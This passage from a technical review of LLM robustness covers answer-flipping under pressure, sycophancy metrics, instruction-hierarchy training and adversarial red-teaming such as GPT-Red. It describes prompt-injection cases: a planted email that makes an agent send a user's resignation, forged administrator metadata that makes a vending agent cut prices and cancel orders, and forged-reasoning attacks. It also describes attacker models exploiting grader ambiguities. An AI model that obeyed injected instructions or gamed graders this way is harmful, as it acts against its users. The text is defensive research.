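| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 79.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 71.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 31.2% |
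| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 28.1% |

Three of the seven models that Nikeghbal and colleagues call frontier models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and all seven ran with reasoning switched off, so the rates don't describe today's leading systems in normal use. They still show that stability can differ widely between models with similar knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 35B qualified for the second stage on similar shares of questions (80% and 83%), but Llama flipped more than four times as often.

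The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the argument. Every challenge begins by stating that the reasoning "supports another choice as correct", and no condition pairs that statement with an irrelevant argument. One-sentence arguments worked about as well as ten-sentence ones, with average flip rates of 48.4% and 50.2%, so the suggestion that another answer is right may alone account for many of the flips.

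The attribution result is easier to interpret because only the note changed. When the note attributed the argument to the model's own work in an earlier session, every model changed its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. This resembles the agent experiments on role confusion, in which plain-text claims about who was speaking affected whether a model obeyed. The note has some relevance, since having once reached a different answer is a reason to check again, but it is misleading because the model had been instructed to write the argument.

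To build MAXFLIP, Nikeghbal and colleagues pooled the ten-sentence arguments from all seven models. For each question, they kept the argument that flipped the most models' answers. They then tested the same seven models on those arguments with randomness turned off, so some of the increase in flip rate follows automatically from the selection. Testing models outside the pool would be fairer. GPT-5.1 wrote 24% of the selected arguments, more than any other model, and its own flip rate barely changed.

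Flip rates also varied by subject, from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes. People can reasonably disagree with some of the answers marked correct in moral disputes, so a few of those flips may be defensible.

### When a model gives in

A single flip rate does not show when a model changes its answer, so *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The study tested nine models on 700 questions, with up to eight follow-up messages per conversation. These messages included misleading hints, emotional appeals, rudeness, and claims that experts or most people disagree. The study counted only conversations that began with a correct answer.

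Let *T* be the follow-up at which the model first gives an answer inconsistent with its original one. The hazard rate at follow-up *t* is the probability of failing at that point, given that the model has not failed before:

$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

The probability of surviving beyond follow-up *t* is the product of the chances of getting past each one so far:

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr)$$

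Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations, with these invented results:

| Follow-up | Still consistent before it | First failures | Hazard rate | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 10.0% | 72% |
| 3 | 72 | 4 | 5.6% | 68% |
| 4 | 68 | 3 | 4.4% | 65% |
| 5 | 65 | 2 | 3.1% | 63% |
| 6 | 63 | 1 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 7 | 62 | 1 | 1.6% | 61% |
| 8 | 61 | 1 | 1.6% | 60% |

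The 60 conversations that don't fail during the test are "censored", because the tester knows only that the model lasted for eight follow-ups. It might have failed at the ninth. A second model with a constant hazard rate of about 6.2% per follow-up would also finish with 60 consistent conversations, so both models have a flip rate of 40% over the whole conversation. But after two follow-ups, 88 of the second model's conversations would still be consistent, compared with 72 of the first model's. If most users challenge an answer only once or twice, the second model is better.

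Li, Krishnan and Padman found that the hazard rate rose sharply when a follow-up differed a lot from the previous one. They also report that cumulative drift, the running total of these differences, protected models from failing. This second claim is doubtful. Drift accumulates only while a conversation lasts, so in analyses that summarise whole conversations, long survival may cause high cumulative drift rather than result from it. The claim also seems to conflict with the paper's comparison of risk groups. The high-risk group, defined as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, had a median survival of only 4.2 rounds, against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. The hazard rate is still a useful way to report a test, even if the paper is wrong about what drives it.

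### Stability and stubbornness

A changed answer counts against a model only if the challenge caused the change and gave no good reason for it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) addresses the first condition by replaying a model's answer word for word, once with a line of pushback and once without. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether a narrator had acted wrongly by pouring water on someone's wound to remove bacteria. The model changed its verdict after the pushback but kept it in the control. The pushback lines include a mild doubt, a confident denial and an insult, none of which contains evidence.

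The second condition requires cases in which the model should change its answer. *Who Flips?* and *Time-to-Inconsistency* start only from correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on both. *FIGS* (2026) makes a similar objection to SYCON Bench, a test in which the user disagrees for five rounds without ever offering a valid reason. Such a test would give the same score to a model that resists only baseless pressure and one that also ignores good arguments, because neither would flip.

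*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes separate measures for unsupported yielding and rational updating. Unsupported yielding means abandoning a right answer under pressure that adds no information, and rational updating means correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A developer who trains a model to yield less needs to track both. One simple summary is the rate of rational updating minus the rate of unsupported yielding. A model that always changes its answer scores 0 (100 − 100), as does one that never changes it (0 − 0). A model that corrects 85% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones scores 75.

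A model that changed its answer whenever a message contained reasons, good or bad, would score perfectly on both of these measures but very poorly on *Who Flips?*. A complete test would present good and bad arguments in the same form, for both right and wrong first answers. Nikeghbal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a sound argument can correct a wrong answer.

Testers also have to decide what counts as evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) takes questions that the model answers correctly on its own and adds user pressure, a supporting text, or both. The text is deliberately false, and the expected answer is the one it supports, so a model that keeps the true answer counts as stubborn. This scoring is fair if the user asked what the text claims. If the user asked what is true, the model should not automatically accept a false statement in a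 document, especially one from a stranger's web page.

### Consistency and attack success

None of the studies cited here tests whether models with less drift or fewer flips also resist attacks better. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters suggest that a jailbreak is an extreme case of drift under rewording, but they used no jailbreak prompts and left the question to future work. Nikeghbal and colleagues say that their flip rate is not meant to measure attack success. A developer therefore can't use a good consistency score in place of an attack test.

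A model's resistance to attacks is plausibly connected to how well it keeps its answers under pressure. Multi-turn jailbreaks wear down a refusal much as repeated challenges wear down an answer, and attackers use the same false claims of rank that swayed models as framing phrases. But an injected command need not contradict anything the model has said, so an assistant could defend every correct answer against bad arguments and still obey a command to upload a password file. Training against known attacks could also lower their success rate without changing the model's general susceptibility to framing. Geng and colleagues mention a set of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts that no longer worked on updated models.

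To show that consistency and resistance to attack are linked, researchers would need to measure both on the same models and control for general capability, which could improve both. With only seven models, as in *Who Flips?*, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing requests within one model would avoid differences in capability. Researchers could reword each of several hundred harmful requests without changing its meaning, measure how often the model's decision to comply or refuse changes, and then test whether the requests with the least consistent decisions are also the easiest to jailbreak.

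## Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers change how a model handles conflicting instructions from different sources by training it on thousands of examples of such conflicts. Each example is paired with either the response that the instruction hierarchy requires or a way of scoring the model's own response. However, a model can learn to respond correctly in training without learning to track which source each instruction came from.

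### The hierarchy as OpenAI first stated it

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. To fix this, they proposed ranking instructions by source, with system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, then tool outputs.

The model should still follow a lower-level instruction if it is aligned, meaning that it fits the higher-level ones. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should speak Spanish. Misaligned instructions, such as a demand to sell a car for $1, oppose the higher-level ones or have nothing to do with them. The model should ignore these, or refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

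Wallace and colleagues automatically generated training examples of aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into pieces. The researchers placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had appeared at the top level. For misaligned instructions, they usually trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-level text.

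| Higher-level instruction | Lower-level text | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the main verbs in the text | An "update" telling the model to become a greeting bot | The verbs in the update |
| Help users to budget, in a friendly tone | A request for reminders to check bank statements | Agreement |
| Help users to find hobbies | An order to push one retailer's expensive equipment on everybody | A refusal |
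| Answer a question by searching the web | A command planted in the search results | The answer the model would have given without the command |

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data, and its robustness improved by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks they had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. But the model also became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks and harmless questions about its system message. They expected powerful attacks to keep working.

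### The rule in its present form

OpenAI has since placed the developer role between system and user, as in the Harmony format. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a post by OpenAI, gives the example of a developer who sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers. When the user asks for the solution to an equation, the tutor should offer a first step instead.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the paper behind that post, write the rule as a procedure. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses and *C<sub>i</sub>* the set of responses that satisfy the *i*-th role, counting from the top. Then

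$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each role narrows the set of acceptable responses, unless doing so would leave none. A response can't both withhold the answer and give it, so the student's demand for the answer has no effect.

Read literally, this rule doesn't protect the password file. The assistant can both summarise the page and upload the file, so the hidden line is compatible with the user's request. The rule gives the right result only if a higher role has already forbidden the upload or told the model not to take instructions from tools. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a tool output as misaligned. A ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but stable interpretation also requires that a source without authority can't add tasks, even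 compatible ones.

The rule is also all-or-nothing for each role. If the student asks for the answer and for a reply in Spanish, no response satisfies the whole message and the tutor isn't lying, so a strict reading would drop the Spanish too. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) more usefully asks the model to reject the conflicting part and help with the rest.

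### Preference optimisation

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model is trained on injected prompts, training should lower the probability of the response the attacker wants as well as raise the probability of the right one. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, there are about 10<sup>265</sup> possible responses of 50 tokens, and making one good response more likely has little effect on most of the others, including the attacker's.

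Preference optimisation does both. Each training example has a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>*. SecAlign takes an ordinary exercise, such as writing a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and adds an instruction from another exercise, such as "Do dinosaurs exist?", to the end of its data. The preferred response is the function, and the rejected one is the answer about dinosaurs. Both responses are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write or rate them. In a tenth of the examples, the injection includes a fake reply to the first task, which makes that task look finished.

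The training minimises the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad r(y) = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a frozen copy made before training gives it, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The log-ratio *r* is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if less likely. The smaller β is, the further the model has to move from the frozen copy to reach the same loss.

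At the start, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training moves the log-ratios to +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. The preferred response is now about 148 times as likely as before, and the rejected one is 148 times less likely. Then

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(0.1 \times [5 - (-5)]\bigr) = -\ln \sigma(1) \approx -\ln 0.731 \approx 0.31$$

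The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −5 and −15 give the same loss of 0.31, although the right response has become less likely. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee better answers. In the SecAlign experiments, the right responses kept their probability, while the average log-probability of the rejected ones fell to about −300, compared with −140 under StruQ, an earlier defence that trains only on right responses.

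The attacks in these experiments tried to make the model print "Hacked". The strongest attack with optimiser-generated text succeeded 27% of the time against a StruQ version of Mistral 7B and 45% of the time against a StruQ version of Llama 3 8B. Against the SecAlign versions of these models, the rates were 1% and 8%. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that white-box attacks have since defeated separation learned by fine-tuning.

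SecAlign has only two levels, trusted instructions and untrusted data, and its loss treats all violations alike. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and weights the loss by the severity of the violation. For example, a tool output that overrides the platform's safety rules is a more severe violation than one that overrides instructions from a lower level.

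### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each response but no target response. Zheng and colleagues built a dataset of 7,192 tasks with responses that a program can score. In one task, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. For half of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message to conflict with the system message. In this example, it added a request to avoid special formatting. The program that counts highlighted sections can score responses to the rewritten task just as well.

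The model first reasons about how the two messages relate, then answers, and the program scores the answer. The table gives scores on the instruction-conflict tasks in IHEval, a public benchmark. The middle column adds a prompt that states that the system message takes precedence and tells the model to think about how the two messages relate. The last column adds the training.

| Model | Reasoning only | With the prompt | With the prompt and training |
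|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The smaller models gained a lot from training. For the newest and largest model, the prompt alone added 20 points and training added only 1.5 more, so a capable model may mostly need to be told the policy. The gains depended on correct rewards, since Qwen3-8B's IHEval score did not improve when Zheng and colleagues gave it random ones. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning improved hierarchy scores but damaged general reasoning, even with a low-rank adapter.

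The training data contained nothing about safety, yet the trained models also resisted more jailbreaks when a system prompt listed what they must not do. Qwen3-8B improved by 22.8 points on one set of harmful requests. Phi-4-mini-reasoning was the exception, becoming more vulnerable on one injection test. Attackers can also imitate the reasoning that a defence relies on, as the forged-reasoning attacks of Ye and colleagues showed.

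Guo and colleagues trained a stronger model, GPT-5 Mini, with checkable rewards. They kept the tasks very easy, such as answering only "yes" or "no" or never revealing a PIN, so that failures would reflect the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the task. A Python program graded every response because a language model might judge wrongly. A separate attacker model wrote the conflicting messages during training.

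Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1% after training. The model followed the right instruction in 95% of conflicts between developer and user, up from 83%, but stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer. On OpenAI's internal injection test, which uses a fixed set of attacks, robustness rose from 44% to 100%, while on the public CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%.

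A better test used 127 paid workers who could revise their attacks. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). But the assignments used the same kinds of task as the training. The trained model also did worse in ordinary use. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

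### Shortcuts in place of roles

The main objection to all of this training is that a model can often produce the right response without learning to rank instructions by source. If injections in the training examples always appear in the same place or concern the same topics, the model can learn to recognize the place or topic instead, and it will then fail when that no longer indicates the instruction's source.

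SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that this taught models to ignore the last instruction in the last message, whoever wrote it. One such model returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The researchers then moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data and retrained. The table compares versions of Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with injections.

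| Version | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Trained with injections at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
| Trained with injections at the beginning or end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The second version has the best security score but is almost useless. The fix lowers that score by two points and restores the model's ability to work, but it removes only one shortcut. Every training injection is still at the start or end of the data, so a model could learn to ignore instructions in both places. Testing with injections in the middle would help reveal this.

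The choice of target responses also affects how well the defence works. SecAlign took them from an old dataset, so the model was partly trained to imitate another model's style. Meta-SecAlign instead used the model's own responses to the clean task and to the injected task alone. When the researchers replaced these with GPT-5's responses, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 4.0% to 36.2%. The defence was weaker even though GPT-5's responses were better written, apparently because they differed more from how the model already wrote.

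Shortcuts based on content are harder to see because they can improve a security score. If every conflict about passwords ends in a refusal, a model may learn to refuse whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues therefore included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as a failure, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Without these tasks, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on tests for excessive refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

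### Conflicts between whole goals

A training set can also cover too few kinds of conflict. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which restrict how. In a request to summarise a paper in exactly three bullet points, the summary is the goal and the three points are a constraint. They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

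To fill the gap, the researchers used 99 simple text operations, each with a Python program to perform it. Every example pairs two operations, each to be applied to the message containing the other. For example, the system message might be an instruction to put the user message inside XML tags, while the user message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response is then the unchanged user message inside the tags, and the wrong one is the system message with its case swapped. The programs generate both responses, so there is no doubt about either. The 99 operations form 9,702 ordered pairs, of which 9,544 remained after the researchers removed those with empty or identical responses.

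They compared four versions of each of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it:

- the original model
- one trained on the 9,544 goal conflicts
- one trained on 6,306 examples of the older kinds of conflict, taken from NVIDIA's set
- one trained on both sets together

All training used DPO with β = 0.1. The tests were IHEval, RuLES, IH-Benchmark and XIH-Bench, which cover formatting rules, competing tasks, protection of secrets and injections in tool outputs, in six languages. None of them resembles the text puzzles used in training. The score is the conflict resistance rate, which is performance on tasks with a conflict divided by performance on the same kind of task without one. A model that succeeds 60% of the time with a conflict and 80% of the time without one scores 75%.

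Training on goal conflicts alone raised the average rate by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. In one test, a README file in a code repository contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen tried to run it, while the trained version summarised the repository and asked the user first. Training on goal conflicts together with the older kinds of conflict raised the rate by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma, compared with training on the older kinds alone. The combined version had two and a half times as much training data, however, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points in every comparison.

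The transfer is impressive for such artificial data, but it doesn't settle whether the models learned roles. Every pair of operations appears in both orders, so the model can't learn that one operation always wins. However, the winning instruction always mentions the "user message" and always comes first, so the model could have learned either of those cues. The wording can't explain success on benchmarks that don't use it, but position might, because a model that followed the first instruction and treated the rest as data would also do well wherever a trusted request precedes a tool's output. Placing the trusted instruction after the untrusted text would test whether the models rely on roles or position. Chen and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would hold against attacks adapted to the trained models.

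### From user conflicts to tool conflicts

In the examples from Zheng and colleagues and from the goal-conflict study, a system message conflicts with a user message. Such conflicts are easy to generate and grade, but an agent's most dangerous conflicts usually involve a tool's output. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested both kinds in 2,323 conflict scenarios, with 365 harmless ones as controls. Across 32 model configurations, each run five times, overall compliance with the higher-priority instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

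| Model | System–user conflicts | User–tool conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The two scores are strongly correlated across models (*r* = 0.83), so following the instruction hierarchy is partly a general ability. But Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.6 are nearly equal in the first column and almost 40 points apart in the second.

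One reason is that the two conflicts require different judgements. When a user challenges a system message, the model has to apply a written rule. When a web page contains an instruction, there may be no written rule against the requested action, and the action may be compatible with the user's task, so the model has to infer from the source alone that the instruction has no authority. McCauley and colleagues tested what happens when the system message supplies the missing rule. A detailed warning about instructions in tool outputs raised Grok 4.20's compliance on user–tool conflicts from 31.0% to 88.9%, so Grok could evidently tell the sources apart well enough to apply the policy once it had one. Nova 2 Lite's compliance rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%, so the missing rule was probably not its main problem.

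Whether models resist an injected instruction also depends heavily on what it asks for, even when the instructions come from the same kind of source and equally lack authority. On average, models resisted 94.0% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets and 86.8% of those to reveal another ticket's details, but only 49.8% of those to change the format or language of the reply. GLM 5 followed the hierarchy in 90.8% of scenarios about disclosure and 38.0% of those about format.

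Memorising attacks would produce this pattern, since a demand for private data resembles known attacks and a request to answer in another language doesn't. The models may also respond to how much harm an instruction could do, which would be sensible but is different from obeying the right source. McCauley and colleagues chose mostly harmless requests to keep general safety training from affecting the results, but they concede that some of the requested actions may overlap with what developers train against.

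Models earned the better scores mostly without refusing the user's task. In a sample of 10,000 scenarios where a model resisted a tool's instruction, a judging model found that 79.0% of the replies completed the user's task fully and another 16.8% substantially. But the scenarios are fixed and contain only one user message each, so Opus 4.6's perfect score on tool conflicts does not measure its resistance to adaptive attacks.

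## Training against automated attackers

A model can memorise any fixed set of training attacks, so IH-Challenge uses a second model to write new ones during training. This is a form of adversarial training, in which one model searches for inputs that make another fail, and the other trains on those inputs. Researchers first used this method on small image classifiers, and developers now apply it to agents that read email and run code.

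### A game between two models

In the running example, the web-page assistant is the defender and the attacker writes the hidden line. Let *t* be a task, which pairs a user's request with something an attacker wants, and let *D<sub>t</sub>* be the set of texts that the threat model lets the attacker plant. When the assistant has finished, *U* is 1 if it completed the user's task and *A* is 1 if it did what the attacker wanted. Otherwise they are 0. The defender succeeds only if *U* = 1 and *A* = 0, so training looks for the weights θ that solve

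$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Bigl[\,\max_{d \in D_t}\; \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\bigl(U(1-A) = 0 \mid t, d\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The attacker picks the most damaging text for each task (the inner maximum), and the defender adjusts its weights to fail as rarely as possible against those texts (the outer minimum).

Nobody can compute the inner maximum, because there are far too many possible texts and an agent's tool calls interrupt the gradient calculations that work for images. A trained attacker model therefore approximates it. The defender learns to resist the attacks this model finds, which may be much weaker or less varied than the worst possible attacks.

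Developers also tend to reward the two sides for slightly different things. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give the attacker a reward of *A* and the defender a reward of *U*(1 − *A*):

| What the agent does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's task | 0 | 1 |
| Both tasks | 1 | 0 |
| Only the attacker's task | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most for usefulness. An assistant that stops work whenever a page looks suspicious gets no reward, so training discourages it from refusing everything. The attacker gets no reward in that row either, so it isn't trained to find attacks that only disable the assistant.

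A common way to train the attacker is to have it write several attacks for the same task and compare them. Each attack's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attack in six succeeds, it scores about +2.2 and the five failures score about −0.4 each, so training makes the successful one more likely. If all six fail, or all six succeed, the rewards are identical and the attacker learns nothing. The attacker therefore can't improve against a defender it never beats, and once it has an attack that always works, training doesn't push it to find others.

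### What an equilibrium would guarantee

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaking as a zero-sum game. In its method, Self-RedTeam, a single model alternates between attacker and defender. The attacker writes a prompt *y*, the defender replies, and a judge gives the exchange a score *r* between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise *r* and the attacker tries to lower it.

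They prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Let *V* be the average score there. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which by assumption scores 0, so *V* can't be negative. The attacker could switch to any single prompt *y*, so no prompt can bring the score below *V*. With π<sub>D</sub>\* as the defender's strategy at equilibrium,

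$$r\bigl(y, \pi_D^{*}(y)\bigr) \;\ge\; V \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } y$$

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, since "safe" here means that the judge gives a score of at least zero. It also doesn't ensure usefulness, because a defender that refuses every prompt satisfies it. The largest assumption is that training reaches an equilibrium. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time on a sample of prompts, and nothing ensures that it ends at a point where no possible prompt would help the attacker. Liu and colleagues concede that this may be hard to achieve in practice.

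They also changed the game for training, adding rewards for correct formatting and for attacks that keep the intent of the original request. Neither reward lowers the other side's reward, so the game they trained on is no longer strictly zero-sum.

Their experiments began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost its safety training. On one set of harmful jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 99.1% before training, 43.2% after training against a fixed set of attacks, and 24.0% after self-play. Both trained versions were also trained on ordinary conversation. The self-play model still failed on about a quarter of the harmful prompts, which is far worse than the defender described in the theorem. Part of its gain may have come from extra caution, since it complied with 80.6% of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, compared with 89.4% for the model trained on fixed attacks.

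The stronger argument for self-play is that it produces more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender settled into a few patterns, such as prompts for disinformation campaigns regardless of its starting prompt. The self-play attacker's prompts were 21.8% more diverse by a measure based on sentence embeddings, because the defender kept learning to resist earlier attacks.

### GPT-Red

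By 2025, OpenAI was training automated attackers against its browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one exploit that these attackers found. The user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks, but wrote in the same post that prompt injection, much like scams that target people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

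OpenAI announced a far larger attempt, GPT-Red, in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training GPT-5.5 as an attacker, with roughly as much computation as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. They believe this is the largest documented safety training run.

The training environments are mostly ordinary tasks from OpenAI's training data with a place for an attack added. In the indirect environments, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, such as an email body, part of a web page or a downloaded report, but not the user's own instruction files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter. Some environments require the attack to be an image, such as a receipt with a malicious address printed on it. In the direct environments, GPT-Red writes a lower-ranked message that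 conflicts with a higher-ranked rule, such as one against revealing a PIN. A third group consists of jailbreaks, in which a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer.

In each round of training, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as sending an access key to an outside server. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack, and it often sees the defender's full response and token probabilities, which is more than most outside attackers could see. Automated checks then reject any attack that breaks the rules of the threat model, and GPT-Red gets no reward for a rejected attack. If the attack passes, the defender continues its task with the malicious text in place. GPT-Red is rewarded for reaching its goal, and the defender is rewarded for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.

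A valid failure is hard to define precisely enough that the attacker can't exploit the definition. In one environment, a system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used such ambiguities. A defender that trains on many of these cases could learn to refuse legitimate requests, which would violate the third condition of the working definition.

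Early versions of GPT-Red trained against a single defender and settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each defender. In a smaller self-play run, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new. This suggests that the run avoided a common problem in self-play, where each side loses the ability to beat strategies that its opponent has stopped using.

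OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. According to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Neither the scenarios nor the goals had appeared in its training. But part of its advantage comes from being able to test and revise its attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no attack training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

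It also succeeded against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included invented metadata that presented the message as coming from a trusted administrator, and this false claim of identity was again enough to gain authority.

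### What GPT-5.6 learned

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. The model improved most clearly against forged reasoning, an attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered independently of Ye and colleagues. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family. On the preprint's own benchmark, the rates were 94.8% and 4.1%. GPT-Red's direct injections now succeed in 0.05% of attempts in environments that OpenAI had kept out of training.

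For indirect attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained on only the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks. They also held out one dataset from each domain and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of attacks on the easiest of these tests and just over 50% on the hardest, so what it learned clearly carried over to new settings, though only partly. Some of the failures are grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues note that noise prevents any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

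OpenAI says GPT-5.6's normal capabilities are unaffected and that it tested for excessive refusals, but its announcement gives no scores for either. The preprint's results end with GPT-5.6, so they don't show whether the method keeps working as the attacker and the model being trained both grow stronger.

### From 0.05% to 20%

The 0.05% is far lower than a figure that Schneier on Security quotes from Anthropic. On Gray Swan's test of indirect injections, attackers broke through GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. The two figures differ in the type of attack, the number of attempts and the attacker, and two further results help to separate the effects of these differences.

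| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Type of attack | Source of the attacks | Attempts counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, held-out environments | Direct | GPT-Red | One | 0.05% |
| OpenAI, competition scenarios | Indirect | GPT-Red | One | Under 4% |
| Gray Swan, Q1 2026 | Indirect | Fixed set of attacks | One | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan, Q1 2026 | Indirect | Fixed set of attacks | 15 | 20.0% |

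The type of attack makes the largest difference. GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both of the first two rows, but its indirect attacks succeeded far more often than its direct ones. The Decoder reports a success rate of about 3.8%, roughly 75 times the direct rate, apparently for the same indirect test. This fits the results of McCauley and colleagues, whose models were on average worse at resisting instructions from a tool than from a user.

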